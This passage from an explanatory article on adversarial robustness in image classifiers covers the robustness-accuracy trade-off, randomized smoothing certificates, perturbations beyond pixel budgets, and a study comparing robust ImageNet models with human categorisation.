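| Both, in the best combination | 99.2% | 9.8% |

No cleverer classifier can avoid the conflict. After the attack, a cat's weak features look exactly like an ordinary dog's, so only the strong feature can separate them. An attacked cat whose strong feature is right looks the same as an unaltered dog whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer. If it answers "cat", it is right about the attacked cats, which make up 95% of all attacked cats, and wrong about the 5% of ordinary dogs that look like them. It follows that

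accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × ordinary error

where 19 is 95/5. A classifier with an ordinary error of 1% can't get more than 19% right under attack. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to its fitted curve, raising top-1 accuracy from 57% to 76% roughly halves the L∞ change needed to fool a model. The paper suggests that a network sensitive enough to distinguish similar dog breeds is also sensitive to small alterations.

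Whether real images force this trade-off is less clear, and the theory itself has exceptions. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, studied attackers who shift the whole distribution of test images by a limited amount. They found trade-offs that remain with unlimited data, but for two normally distributed classes and shifts measured by the L2 norm, the trade-off vanished. A similar result for ordinary L2 attacks is easy to see when the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction. If the classes have means μ and −μ, and w holds the weights of a linear classifier, then

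accuracy under attack = Φ(w·μ / (σ × length of w) − ε/σ)

The attack subtracts ε/σ whatever the weights are, so the same weights give the best ordinary accuracy and the best accuracy under attack. An L∞ attack subtracts more for some weights than for others, so there can be a trade-off between the two accuracies.

Mehrabi and colleagues also cite an argument that additional unlabelled images can reduce the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. This makes sense if part of the lost accuracy comes from having too few images to learn features that are both robust and accurate. CIFAR-10 results since 2017 are consistent with this, since accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack rose together as training sets grew, though networks and training methods also improved. The drop in accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class.

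The argument of Tsipras and colleagues depends on the strong feature being wrong 5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, people assigned the labels by looking at the images, and alterations within the budget are usually too small to change what people see. A classifier that relied on the same features as those people would therefore be accurate and robust on most images. The trade-off must hold for images where the alteration changes what people see, or where the label depends on details they don't notice. For other images, the accuracy lost so far seems to come mostly from limits in data, network size and training methods. This argument concerns which classifiers could exist, and nobody has yet trained a robust one without losing some accuracy.

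### Guarantees from added noise

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a later attack can always lower it. Randomised smoothing provides a lower limit. It starts from a classifier h and builds a new classifier g:

g(x) = the class that h most often gives to x + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that h gives the noisy image the most common class, A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 norm below R can alter the answer of g, where

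R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

As in the argument about errors in noise, the worst case in the proof is a flat boundary. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the probability of A falls no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and that of any other class rises no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as r is less than R, the distance at which these two bounds are equal. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or 0.73.

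The guarantee holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented. Engineers estimate p_A and p_B from many noisy copies of the image, so the guarantee has a small, known probability of being wrong. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) demonstrates that an attacker who is allowed a larger change can find an altered image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong and still certifies.

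Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify a top-1 accuracy of 49% on ImageNet against changes with an L2 norm below 0.5. A change at that limit, spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 colour values, alters each value by about a third of a level. RobustBench's L∞ budget for ImageNet lets each value change by up to 4 levels, so the L2 norm can reach 6.1.

The formula makes that gap hard to close. Suppose a classifier assigns class A to all 100,000 noisy copies of an image. With 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least 0.99993, which certifies a radius of at most about 3.8σ. A radius of 6.1 would require σ = 1.6. The standard deviation of that noise is larger than the whole colour range, so no photograph would be recognisable.

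*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants of smoothing that add adversarial training or use other noise to certify regions that aren't round. It also describes proofs of smoothing's limits. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues used a related method of adding noise to guarantee 45% accuracy against L2 changes of up to 0.5. The best model on RobustBench scores 87.28% under attack with the same limit on changes. The two figures are for different networks, so they don't show how much of the difference is real robustness that the proof can't capture.

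### Changes that no pixel budget covers

Both the attacks and the guarantees concern images very close to the original in pixel values. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or moving it sideways by one pixel can change pixel values by more than the budget allows, and photographing the object from another side changes nearly every value. A network can have perfect robust accuracy and still misclassify the rotated photograph or the new view, because the loss includes neither.

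Engineers could extend the inner search to include rotations or viewpoints, as the 3D-printed turtle attack did. The network would then train on the worst angle the search found. But someone has to specify each kind of change beforehand, and some are hard to define. No simple formula describes every way a frog can look, and the budget is only a convenient substitute for one.

### Robust networks and human categories

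If adversarial training made networks categorize images as people do, they might still classify images correctly after such changes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether it does, using images that don't have to be near any photograph. They took four strong ImageNet classifiers, adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that the two would confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car".

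The images came from BigGAN, a program that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. The search adjusted BigGAN's inputs, so most results contained object-like shapes instead of static. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images.

People mostly agreed with each other. In each group of ten, the majority answer of the other nine predicted a person's choice about 85% to 87% of the time. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, and these figures stayed close to 50% even when all ten people agreed.

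An average of 50% was unavoidable, because the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one of them. But no classifier did clearly better than the others. If one had categorised images as people do, it would have matched people's choices far more often, and the others far less. In the team's simulations, such a classifier would have matched between 85.5% and 87.9% of the choices.

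Seventeen other robust models that were not used to make the images provide a fairer comparison. They matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The images may still be unusually hard for these models, because they were selected for disagreement among similar models, and this kind of selection also lowered scores on ImageNet-A. But the images were less hard for people, so the models must be using different category boundaries from people.

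All 21 classifiers were adversarially trained, so the study doesn't measure whether adversarial training makes networks agree more with people. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with a robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one, so adversarial training may help somewhat. But among the 17 additional models, those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree more with people, so there is little reason to expect further gains on RobustBench to remove the difference between networks and people.
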